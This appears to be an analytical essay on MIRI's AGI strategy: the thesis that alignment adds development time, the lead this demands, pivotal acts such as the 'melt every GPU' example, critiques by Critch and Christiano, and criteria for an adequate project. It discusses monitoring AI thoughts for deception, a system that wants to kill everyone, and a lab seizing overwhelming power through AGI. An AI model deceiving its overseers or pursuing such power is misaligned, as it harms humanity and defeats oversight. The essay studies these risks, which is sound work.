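# Alignment time, lead time and the pivotal act in MIRI's strategy

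## What does the added-time thesis say, and why does it make a lead necessary?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, works on the risk of catastrophe from very capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000. Its main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and act across at least as wide a range of tasks as people can. Alignment means making an AI reliably do what its builders intend, without catastrophic side effects. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, introduced alignment to an audience at Google as a subfield of AI research.

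In February 2017 Yudkowsky argued that an aligned AGI takes much longer to develop than an unaligned one, so a careful developer who starts level with a careless one will finish second. If this added-time thesis is right, a careful project needs a time lead over the first rival that would run a dangerous AGI. It then has to use that lead to stop the rival, by what MIRI calls a pivotal act.

The added-time thesis presupposes an older idea, which Bostrom (2012) called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The idea is that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A machine does not come to care about people just by getting better at chemistry or strategy. If orthogonality were false, developers could work on capability alone and good conduct would follow without extra time. Yudkowsky was writing for people who already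 accepted orthogonality but still doubted that alignment would add significantly to development time.

### The proposition

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) worded the thesis as a claim that readers could vote on. On Project Path 1, a responsible project builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its probability of success above 25%. On Project Path 2, a project that cuts every possible corner builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on it. Both projects have access to the same ideas and discoveries about AI capabilities, and to similar computing power. Yudkowsky's claim is that Path 1 ordinarily takes more serial time than Path 2, by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less.

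Serial time is calendar time that extra people or computers cannot shorten. Soares illustrates it with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. The job therefore takes at least 25 years, however many researchers work on it. If AGI is 26 years off, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also gets all 900 years of parallel work done.

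Given the 25% figure, a project on Path 1 may still fail almost three times in four. A project therefore needs the thesis's added time just to have a rather poor chance of success, and would presumably have to wait longer for better odds.

### Why alignment should take longer

Yudkowsky began with what he called the outside view, which means judging a project by how similar projects have gone. Engineers normally need at least 50% more time, he wrote, when they face a strong rather than a minimal demand for any one of these properties:

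- safety of any kind
- robust behaviour in new one-shot situations that nobody can test in advance
- robust behaviour under strong forces
- reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure
- resilience when strong optimisation pushes the system down unusual paths
- conformity to complicated details of what the user wants

An aligned AGI needs all of them. In a comment on the Arbital page (Arbital was a website for explanatory articles), Yudkowsky added that a system needing even two of them would be unusually lucky to avoid the extra 50%.

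Yudkowsky's examples are mostly from engineering. Nobody can correct a space probe after launch, so its builders do an extraordinary amount of checking beforehand. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. By his figure, NASA paid 100 times the usual cost per line to get almost bug-free code for some projects, with several reviews and a chain of approval for every element. The OpenBSD project, which aimed to produce a secure operating system, had to keep its code more minimal than the larger Linux projects did, and Yudkowsky guessed that approving each element added a lot more than 50% to the time per function. He also suggested that surgeons would work much faster if they were operating on large plants and could kill a tenth of them.

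The extra time in such cases has ordinary causes. Teams write whole extra modules, enforce some properties throughout the system, test longer and wait longer for approval of each change. They also give up the faster solution they could have used if an explosion did not matter.

For AGI in particular, Yudkowsky based his argument on how little its builders will understand. The Space Shuttle's engineers could not know in advance that the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, would behave unexpectedly, so they could not put their extra effort there alone. A team that builds an AGI in a hurry is in the same position and has to over-engineer everything. He then listed precautions that he thought would probably add time. A careful team lets the AGI optimise only small pieces and does the remaining work by hand, while a careless team can let the AGI improve itself. The careful team builds monitoring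 tools, perhaps including a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. It cannot put an enormous neural network into a component it has to trust, because nobody could see what the network was doing. It keeps its code off Amazon's rented servers. People approve the system's major actions, so it can go only as fast as they do. Before deployment, the programmers talk at length with the AGI about what it expects to happen, while colleagues slow it down to look at its internal thoughts. When something strange happens, the team stops and rethinks, whereas a careless team would try patches until the system ran again.

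Soares wrote a longer list in July 2017, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a team that could have its system improving itself within a year if it ignored the consequences, and asked what could force that team to stop and rebuild. The team might forbid the system to think about deceiving people, then find that the ban also destroyed the system's ability to ask the programmers clarifying questions. Or it might want an alarm for dangerous thoughts, then find that the "thoughts" arose from many scattered parts of the system and couldn't be monitored without an extensive redesign. Soares estimated that several of these repairs would each take many months. He also worried that readers would mistake the list for a forecast. The items were the first that came to mind, and he expected a more embarrassing underlying problem, in which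 the team's tools show that the system wants to kill everyone and the team has no idea how to change that.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that people tend to estimate optimistically, especially in AI. He cited the story that early researchers gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. He also recalled an experiment in which students' "best case" and "average case" forecasts were indistinguishable, and reality was usually slightly worse than their worst case. A sensible planner corrects for this optimism before knowing what will cause the delay. Yudkowsky wrote that alignment could therefore be easy in theory and still take 50% longer in practice.

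### How far the analogies support a number

This evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Several of the comparisons are about money or effort, while the thesis is about calendar time. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) has a formula for converting effort into time, which its developers fitted to 161 software projects. In the manual's worked example, calendar time grows as effort to the power 0.328, because a bigger job normally gets a bigger team. At that rate, a project takes 50% longer when it needs about 3.4 times the effort. NASA's hundredfold cost per line would mean a schedule about four and a half times as long, though the formula shouldn't be trusted for so large an extrapolation.

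Ordinary reliability takes far less extra effort and time. Softstar Systems' *SystemStar Guided Tour*, which describes a commercial estimating tool based on the same family of models, puts a project with very low required reliability at 82% of the effort of a nominal one. Moving up to nominal therefore adds about 22% to the effort and, by the same formula, only about 7% to the schedule. A space probe needs far more than nominal reliability, but these figures mean that "safety of any kind" is too broad a category, and that the 50% has to come from the extreme cases. Yudkowsky counts AGI among them because a failure could be impossible to correct.

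NASA's shuttle software is better evidence, because some of the work to make it safe added serial time. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes about 420,000 lines of flight code and a staff of roughly 275. After the contractor delivered each release, six to nine months normally passed before it flew, while NASA verified and validated the software and crews trained on it. A reckless operator could have skipped most of that. The percentage added still depends on how long development took, since six months adds 50% to a one-year development but 17% to a three-year one.

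There is also some direct evidence from AI, though it is now old. One of the taxes described in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, is the calendar time between a raw pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 that took about nine months. With data and code to reuse, OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months. This seems to be evidence against a large fixed delay, but Leike expected the techniques to stop working on more capable models. Yudkowsky would not have counted those months as added time anyway. His page distinguishes training an AI to obey orders from "real value alignment", and a careless company would do that sort of training too, since most of OpenAI's customers preferred the models that had gone through it.

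My reading would be unfair to the thesis if it left the impression that 50% is an extreme figure.

 

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sorts opinions on the difficulty of safe AI by how much safety would cost relative to the system. A cost of 1–10% is easy, 10–100% is medium, and anything above 100% is hard or near impossible. Yudkowsky's 50% threshold falls in the middle of the medium band, and Dafoe cites another Yudkowsky essay for the hard band. 50% is a reasonable default for planning, but it is still a guess, and none of the listed analogies measures it.

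### The arithmetic of a lead

If the careless path takes T years, the added time under the thesis is at least 0.5T or 2 years, whichever is smaller. This minimum grows with T until T = 4, then stays at 2 years.

A careful project also needs time to act once it has its AGI. A careless project takes T years to build AGI, a careful one takes D years longer, and the protective act takes A years. If the careful project starts at year 0, it finishes acting at year T + D + A. A careless rival that starts L years later has its AGI at year T + L. The careful project succeeds only if it finishes acting before then, which requires a lead L greater than D + A.

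| Careless path (T) | Least added time (D) | D as a share of T | Lead needed if A is three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 years | 50% | more than 0.75 years |
| 3 years | 1.5 years | 50% | more than 1.75 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 50% | more than 2.25 years |
| 8 years | 2 years | 25% | more than 2.25 years |

If T = 3 and D = 1.5, a careful project with a one-year lead has an aligned AGI at year 4.5, while the rival has an unaligned one at year 4. The careful project is six months too late, even without counting A. With a two-year lead and A = 0.25, it finishes at year 4.75, three months before the rival. But if one more redesign raises D to 2, it finishes three months after the rival. The value of D in the table is only the minimum that the thesis allows.

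L ends when the first project that would not hold back reaches AGI, and that may not be the second project to get there. In an online chat in early September 2021, an anonymous participant told Yudkowsky that the nearest competitor was at most N years behind, with N below two, and that building an aligned AGI would take longer than N years even for a team that could already build an unaligned one. Some competitor who did not care about safety would therefore get there first. But the participant also objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, and asked why anyone would build one.

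Yudkowsky answered that many of the current actors would be eager to, because they would find it exciting or profitable and would not expect it to destroy the world. He sketched a scenario in which DeepMind gets AGI first and another group gets it a year later. If that group is Anthropic, he could imagine it also declining to turn its system up. After two years, though, the technology starts to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal the code from one another. Here Anthropic's restraint extends L from one year to about two. L ends when any group goes ahead, and each additional group that gets the technology makes that more likely.

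The thesis gives no reason to think that anyone has a lead. It assumes equal ideas and computing power in order to isolate the time that alignment adds. If the projects also started at the same time, L would be zero and the careful project would lose for any positive D. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* calls a system "date-competitive" to the extent that it can arrive sooner than its competitors, or not much later. By Yudkowsky's argument, an aligned AGI is not date-competitive without a head start.

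The thesis assumes that teams have the same ideas and resources, so a lead has to come from superior resources or from ideas that rivals don't have, which requires secrecy. The preface to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* calls for both, and for a lead of more than a year. That would be enough for the team Soares imagined, one year from a self-improving system, if alignment took only the minimum of six months, but it would not be enough for a team three years away.

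## What was the lead meant to be used for?

In December 2017 MIRI published an outline of how a careful project might use a lead. The outline starts from a good long-run future and works backwards, asking at each step how that outcome would most likely have come about, until it reaches something researchers could already work on:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about. MIRI thought that people could say very little about this with confidence yet, and that anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
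2. Before that comes a stable period, in which people have time to gain the knowledge and judgement they need.
3. Before a stable period can begin, somebody has to end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could destroy the world by building an unaligned AGI.
4. Ending it takes some technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have a task-based AGI do a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs.
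6. Those jobs call for a minimal aligned AGI, meaning an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.
7. Two things would make such a system possible. (a) A "strategically adequate" project, with the secrecy, leadership and resources for the job, has a technological edge large enough to let it spend a substantial amount of time on safety. (b) Its developers know which part of the system is solving which problem, and how the parts interact.
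8. To have that knowledge, leading researchers must steer early towards AGI designs that are relatively easy to understand and align.

Steps 7a and 8 both depend on the added time. In step 7a, the lead covers it. Step 8 goes further than the added-time thesis, because MIRI expected most approaches to AGI to need "long, multi-year delays" if developers tried to align them afterwards. The minimum added time in Yudkowsky's thesis never exceeds two years. A project that had picked the wrong kind of design could lose more than that, and a lead of a year or two wouldn't be enough. The lead has to exceed the added time plus the time needed to act, so choosing the right design early and keeping its capabilities minimal reduces the lead a project needs.

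Yudkowsky had believed something like step 8 for years. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he said he had never had much hope of approaching a random AGI project on the brink of disaster with results that would make its AI safe. The project would need to have worked with enough concern for safety from the start. This had become more urgent by 2017, when MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that its researchers, on average, gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. That left less time to influence designs and made it more likely that the groups already in the field would build AGI.

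Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to correct two misreadings of the outline in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. The outline described how MIRI thought success would most likely come about, if it came at all, but some readers took it for MIRI's own plan. MIRI's part was research on step 8, and it was not trying to develop AGI itself. The word "minimal" in "minimal aligned" refers to capabilities, but other readers took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers should do a little safety work and deploy at once. Developers should instead over-engineer for safety and leave out every capability the job doesn't need, because each extra capability is another thing to align and another point of failure.

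Keeping the system weak was also not meant to replace making it safe. Bensinger wanted a design that would still work, or fail safely, if the system turned out much smarter than its builders had intended. A commenter asked whether a team with a known, unsolved flaw could just run its system at a scale where the flaw shouldn't show. The reply was that a team relying heavily on this approach for its first AGI would be in a really bad state.

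### Why a limited system first

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. Bostrom calls this a genie. A sovereign pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. The sovereign MIRI had in mind would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The AGI in steps 5 and 6 is both task-directed, which describes where its goals come from, and minimal, which describes how much it can do.

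MIRI once aimed to build a sovereign, a world-altering friendly AI. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI's strategy, dates this plan to about 2013. A commenter there remembered an intentional switch to a limited system around 2016, but was not very confident of the date.

MIRI had several reasons to think the limited system would be easier. It can ask its users what they mean before and during a task, provided it notices that the order is ambiguous. It needs only enough power for the task, while a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The task also has an end, and it is probably easier to explain to an AGI what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients than to explain everything that people value. Arbital describes the total gain as at most a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

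Yudkowsky argued in *Limited AGI* (2017) that the limits should keep the system from running a dangerous search at all, which is safer than running it and relying on the answer to be harmless. He also warned that such limits are harder to design than they look, since a system can often derive a forbidden ability from more general ones.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, doubted in the comments on Arbital that the restriction was worthwhile. He argued that a genie that needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision will soon become impractical, especially when the person needs other AIs' help to decide. He preferred an agent that predicts what instruction its user would give. It would sometimes predict wrongly, but he expected those errors to be ordinary mistakes, unlike the pursuit of an alien goal. Yudkowsky replied that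 a design that did something pivotal, and could kill its users only through a mistaken prediction, would already be a full solution in principle, and that Christiano hadn't produced one. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a genie, but he also gave some probability to the two sharing nearly all of the difficulty, which would make a sovereign only about 1% harder.

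Christiano's complaint about cost seems right for an AI meant to run companies or compete in an economy for years. It applies less to one that does a single job and stops, which is what the 2017 outline called for. But the operators decide whether it stops, and according to Arbital, the obvious disadvantage of a task-directed AGI is that its users are continually tempted to use it for something else.

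### What counts as pivotal

The limited system would be used to perform a pivotal act, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, this means an action that secures a win for humanity or drastically raises the chance of one.

Yudkowsky deliberately defined "pivotal act" narrowly and asked people not to stretch the term, because he expected researchers to argue that whatever they were already doing was relevant in the end. For instance, a paper on self-driving cars and unemployment might help the economy, which might improve relations between countries, which might make an arms race less likely. Each link is possible, but the paper is one small input among thousands. Arbital also discusses a tightly confined AI that can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance. It would advance mathematics,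 which is useful for alignment, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would save the world. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis don't count either, because neither would solve the alignment problem.

Arbital illustrates the definition with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and most of the other cards are lesser AIs such as voice assistants. The dealing continues until an ace appears, no matter how many voice assistants come first. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

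Uploading human researchers is an example of using the lead to gain more time for alignment work. Suppose a limited AGI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would experience about 27 years for each calendar day that passed for their rivals. They could finish the 25 years of serial work in Soares's example in about 22 hours.

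Other candidates include a large increase in human intelligence and an AGI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology is only a borderline case.

Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered events that destroy the world. This made questions such as "what is the easiest pivotal act?" hard to answer sensibly, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, the definition then narrowed to good outcomes, and the bad ones became "existential catastrophes".

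The post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that some people stretch the term "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for using it, so a six-year delay is enough if the plan needs six years.

A more basic objection in the same comments is that the definition assumes small changes don't add up. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe mostly through many layers of protection, and heroic rescues contribute little. Bensinger answered that this is a general rule about complex systems and doesn't help identify exceptions. That's fair, but it doesn't show that AGI is an exception. In the deck of cards, forty improvements of one percentage point each would raise the chance of a red ace from 50% to 90%, yet none of them would be pivotal by the definition. The guard is useful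 against people who want funding for irrelevant papers, but it can't settle whether many modest, relevant measures would be enough.

### Burning all GPUs

The best-known example of a pivotal act is melting every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which developers train most large AI models. In a dialogue with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky described using an AGI to build tiny self-replicating machines that would spread through the open air, melt every GPU, and do nothing else. Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend anyone to carry out this act.

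He offered this example to indicate how much power a pivotal act requires and how far such an act lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people will discuss as serious politics. He thought it a poor choice in practice, because machines loose in the open world would involve too many details to align. He had in mind another act that would be easier to align, also outside the Overton window, but he didn't say what it was. The example therefore shows why he thought a great deal of power was necessary, but readers can't use it to check whether any act is both powerful enough and appreciably easier to align.

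Yudkowsky expected that, at best, very few actors would have AGI for three months to two years after it existed and could scale to dangerous levels. This best case assumed that many other social difficulties had already been resolved. After that period, too many people would have code that would destroy the world once somebody scaled it up. The first actors would have to prevent this before the period ended.

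That is very tight given the added-time thesis. Suppose the window opens when the careful project could first have built an unaligned AGI. If the careless path took three years, alignment takes at least another 18 months, so a two-year window leaves at most six months for the act. If the careless path took four years or more, the minimum added time uses up the whole two years. A three-month window is too short unless the careless path took less than six months. In most cases, a project would therefore need a design that avoids the usual delay, which makes step 8 of the 2017 outline nearly indispensable.

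Ngo suggested instead using the first AGIs to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would be more dangerous than having them engineer tiny machines, because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and may have to model human psychology in great detail, and both bring it close to knowing how to do harm. He argued that anyone who could safely get that work out of an AI could carry out a less demanding pivotal act first.

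Ngo replied that an AI might understand a subject better than people do without being much of an agent. He could imagine one that proved theorems far beyond human ability but had no goals in the real world, or one that did good science for a few days and then lost track of what it was doing because nobody had trained it to keep going for longer. Yudkowsky agreed that a narrow theorem-prover might well be safer, and said that if proofs alone could save the world he would drop everything else and work on that. But science, he argued, means forming hypotheses about the real world and often planning experiments in it. He compared the position to building a system that drives red cars, which may never drive a blue one but would be able to if anything inside it inclined it to. He agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was one of the obvious precautions, though he did not think such precautions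 would make the problem safe even in combination.

The disagreement is about which abilities come first, and Paul Christiano sided with Ngo in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expected AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it became catastrophically dangerous, and thought people could check its proposals because checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field. This weakens the claim that some other act must come first, though it does not make Ngo's idea safe. Arbital's uploaded researchers are also a way of solving alignment faster, but their minds are human, so nobody has to align them from scratch.

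### Who would do it, and how others would react

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued that a plan of this kind does damage long before anyone has an AGI. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he considered an institution that means to shut down all rival projects by force, by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running mass media campaigns or making threats. It has to hire people comfortable with using force. Other organisations won't trust it, and as it grows its own staff will trust one another less. Employees leave and talk, so rivals learn that the institution is willing to attack them. They become afraid, race harder and take more risks. If the institution does get its powerful technology, there will be pressure to use it quickly, before someone else interferes.

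Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that an unsafe project would probably build one eventually if the world allowed it. He denied that the first safe project must therefore destroy the others' hardware. He argued that well before AGI, a company will have surprising abilities it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. Critch thought humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning it.

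Some commenters said this misdescribed the people Critch was criticising, who know that governments could in principle act but have given up on persuading them in time. If so, the disagreement is mostly about how likely that persuasion is to work, and the strength of Critch's case depends heavily on the answer.

Some history bears on the claim about racing. Wei Dai argued that MIRI's early plan to build a friendly AI predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. Shane Legg first met the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky had made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. Steven Byrnes replied that the talks and introductions were separate from the plan, and guessed that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful. Byrnes's version seems more plausible. If he is right, this history provides little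 evidence about Critch's fear, which concerns a front-runner that rivals think might succeed.

In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed getting the same sort of result through many institutions. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if various states and companies each built and installed part of it. He thought the process would be safer and more practical because it could happen piecemeal and would alarm people less.

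Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's example involved just as much coercion, only less openly, since somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence Critch had in mind against countries that refused, who would control the weapons, and how anyone could be sure such a regime would stay friendly to its citizens. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

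This is a good answer to the example, which Critch had asked readers to accept as pivotal for the sake of argument, but it doesn't answer the complaint about intentions. A treaty that several governments negotiate and enforce may involve force too, but rivals can learn of it in advance and try to change its terms, which they can't do with a laboratory's private plan to disable them.

Bensinger objected to a shared process because of the time it would take. He expected careful projects to be at a major speed disadvantage already, and every extra institution that has to agree makes a plan slower and adds ways for it to fail. He wanted people to discuss both acts and processes, but thought that if the future is saved, there is only about a 2–5% chance that a process is what saves it. His point holds for steps that must come after the careful project has AGI. A process that starts years earlier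 and slows the careless projects down would instead lengthen the lead.

Two of the disagreements Christiano listed in 2022 challenge the pivotal act itself. One of them, the fifth on his list, is that no single act needs to be pivotal. Aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and giving convincing demonstrations of the risk. They could also use up the "free energy", meaning the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. This depends on AI improving gradually enough for many aligned systems to be at work before any one system can overpower everybody. If the first AGI is far ahead of whatever preceded it, aligned AIs may not have time to do these things.

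Christiano's sixth disagreement would stand even then. A laboratory able to restrict the world's computers against the will of governments has overwhelming hard power, which it could also use to dictate a new world order. States would be right to see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly and effectively they would respond. Ordinary political influence would need unusual success to achieve the same restrictions, but Christiano still gave it a much better chance than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

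Limiting the AGI to "minimal" capabilities does not help much here, because they are minimal compared with those of a sovereign AGI. An AGI that can melt every GPU on Earth is a weapon whatever its orders are, and other governments would have only its operators' word that they meant to do nothing more with it. A project planning such an act would have to stay ahead of states as well as rival laboratories, or have the support of at least one powerful state.

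## What would a project need in order to gain and use a lead?

In its 2017 outline, MIRI relied on a "strategically adequate" project with a technological edge, and promised to say more later about what would make a project adequate. Yudkowsky had drafted an answer a month earlier, for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI's staff repeatedly tried to rewrite it but never liked the result, and published the original draft almost unchanged in May 2022. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes six qualities of a project, each at several levels from "token" upwards.

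| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody with real power over the project rejects the very idea of aligning AGI or wants an AGI in every household | The whole board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and accepts that technical leaders can erase the disks if it ever tries to release the AI |
| Research closure | Staff can keep some ideas and code from outsiders, at moderate cost to their careers | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what their own work requires |
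| Operational security | Random people can't wander through the building | A major government can't steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort; the code runs in a guarded room with no outside network connection |
| Common good | Members don't openly praise dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders aim in the long run at what humanity would want on reflection, and put not destroying humanity first |
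| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what its owner wants | A technical lead who can invent new, deep safety measures has almost unlimited authority |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead that rivals could not obviously close even if they tried |

The resource levels come with rough time estimates. An "improving" project, one level above token, can reach a goal it concentrates on a year or more before the rest of the field, unless DeepMind pursues the same goal. An adequate project has a two-year lead. The highest level, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic, is a single worldwide Manhattan Project that could spend ten or more extra years on alignment.

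The two-year figure for an "adequate" lead is also the cap on the minimum delay in the added-time thesis. The document doesn't connect the two figures, so any link between them is an inference. If a careless project needs three years or more, the minimum delay alone would take up most or all of a two-year lead. Such a lead is therefore enough only when AGI is fairly quick to build or alignment adds less time than the thesis claims.

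### Why one weak dimension can cancel the lead

Yudkowsky expected a period of a year or longer in which the project could not yet trust its AGI with the pivotal act, but anyone who removed the safeguards could make the system destructive. This period is roughly the time that alignment adds, when the careful team already has a system that a careless team would run but is still making it safe. The project's head start gives no protection against someone who copies the system during this period, because they skip the research, or against the project's own board if it decides to publish the code. This is why Yudkowsky wanted a way to erase the disks.

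Leaked ideas do less damage than leaked code, but still a great deal. Yudkowsky estimated that they would let others build an unaligned AGI with 10% of the labour. By the COCOMO II formula, a project that needs a tenth of the labour takes about 47% as long, so a rival that would have needed four years would need a little under two. The formula may not hold for AGI, but it suggests that a project could survive an early leak of ideas, while a leak near the end would use up most or all of a two-year lead.

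By 2021 Yudkowsky was applying this reasoning to the whole field. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing. They need publications to earn status and higher salaries, and they get more credit for disclosing more. He ranked the forms of disclosure from least to most time used up: a quiet internal result, a public demonstration, a paper explaining the method, the code, and the trained model. He thought it futile to hope that everyone would act against their own interests, so he wanted laboratories to pay and promote people for work that stayed inside the laboratory.

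Yudkowsky argued that a project could not wait to close its research until everybody could see that a system would scale to AGI. By then nearly all of the prerequisites would be public, the next group would need only about three more months, and the fourth group would not hold back even if the first three did. He also thought it was not enough to keep ideas inside a company where 150 employees knew them and every system administrator could copy the models. Some employees would talk to outsiders, and people of doubtful loyalty would take copies once a crisis was visible. He wanted small sealed groups inside laboratories, and said that a project with five particular people at Anthropic, cut off from the rest of the company, might be a start. One anonymous participant thought this quite feasible, because the big laboratories already left some work unpublished and money could buy the computing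 power.

Withholding an idea can protect a useful part of a project's lead even if somebody else will soon find it. The 2017 document mentions that "somebody always says" this will happen, with six months as the usual estimate. Even if that estimate is right, six months is a quarter of an adequate lead. But withholding an idea delays rivals only if they need it and can't work around it, and one laboratory's silence does little to slow the field while others go on publishing. The argument against publishing is therefore much stronger for a project protecting its own lead than for a researcher hoping to slow everyone down.

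Commenters on Yudkowsky's document pointed out limits and drawbacks of secrecy. Ofer noted that even a project with excellent security can lose researchers who join a competitor or start their own AGI company, taking what they've learned with them. CronoDAS worried about groupthink, since each additional person who understands the work might notice a disastrous mistake. Secrecy protects the project's lead, but it also cuts the technical leader off from most of the people who could correct him, which is serious for a project that may get only one chance.

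The conflict between getting strong security and keeping control of the project is harder to resolve. Yudkowsky defined excellent security as military grade, but doubted that anyone should seek it, because he could not see how to trust an organisation with that kind of force to run the project or pursue the common good. He didn't want the project to answer to Trump, Putin or the United Nations Security Council. He thought that even trying to get the government of Iceland to protect the project would probably make things worse, because of the mindset it would promote. Without government protection, a private project would have to rely on its own guards and vetted staff to keep out the world's intelligence services, while planning an act that their governments would regard as an attack.

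Giving the job to an intelligence agency would not be an easy solution. Yudkowsky guessed that the US National Security Agency could reach the "improving" level of resources. A commenter called lc, who has friends who find software flaws for a living, disagreed. In lc's view, the agency does well when success is obvious to a non-technical manager, as when staff break into a particular brand of router, but the same managers could not tell good AI research from bluff.

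A project also cannot easily fix a weakness by merging with a stronger partner, because in Yudkowsky's view the merged project inherits the weaker partner's level. A small, careful group that joined a large laboratory would gain its computers and researchers, but also its board and publication habits.

### The verdicts of 2017

Yudkowsky wrote that there were "literally zero projects" a researcher who cared about the common good could join, and that none was close.

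DeepMind came closest on resources. It had many excellent people and unshared tools, and Yudkowsky understood that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had been deliberately trying to build an adequate lead. DeepMind needed more closure to keep that advantage, and it still had to become adequate on the other dimensions. Command was an obvious difficulty. Larry Page, then chief executive of DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is Yudkowsky's example of someone who fails even the token standard. In Yudkowsky's account, Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically and was liable to see alignment as keeping AI "chained up".

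OpenAI had enough money and talent for a token score on resources, if it had been adequate on everything else. Yudkowsky objected to its openness. In December 2015 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, apparently wanted to publish the code of superhumanly capable AI. If Musk could sway a majority of the board, OpenAI also failed the token standard for command. Musk left the board in February 2018. Yudkowsky also blamed him for destroying DeepMind's chance of a long lead by starting an arms race and a fashion for openness.

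When the document came out, Rob Bensinger wrote in the comments that as of 2022 there was still no project anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions, and that he didn't believe a secret one existed. He expected that MIRI would want to publicize an adequate project widely, so that people would concentrate their resources on it.

### Whom the plan asks people to trust

The requirement for alignment mindset is the hardest to accept as written. The project needs somebody with a "security mindset", roughly the habit of questioning every assumption a design depends on, whereas a person with ordinary paranoia only blocks the attacks that come to mind. Yudkowsky argued that people who lack this skill can't recognise it in others, so a billionaire or government that starts a new AGI project will almost always hire the wrong person. In practice, he wrote, getting it right "essentially has to go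 through trusting me or Nate Soares", though he added a qualification about Paul Christiano.

If outsiders can't recognise the skill, they also can't tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares have it. A funder who followed the advice would be relying on the word of the two people it favours. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he called the lack of instructions that don't depend on particular people "the real killer". The adequate level also requires someone who has already shown they can originate deep new alignment measures. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares felt by 2022 that their past research had failed, and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. Bensinger explained that the work had produced results too slowly, which is different from producing none, and someone can be right about how hard a problem is without being able to solve it. But this record still makes the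 two of them weak candidates by the document's own standard.

A version of the requirement that depends less on particular people would still hold. An adequate project also writes down the assumptions its safety depends on and monitors whether they are true. If the project's secrecy allowed it, independent experts could inspect those assumptions instead of trusting anyone's judgement.

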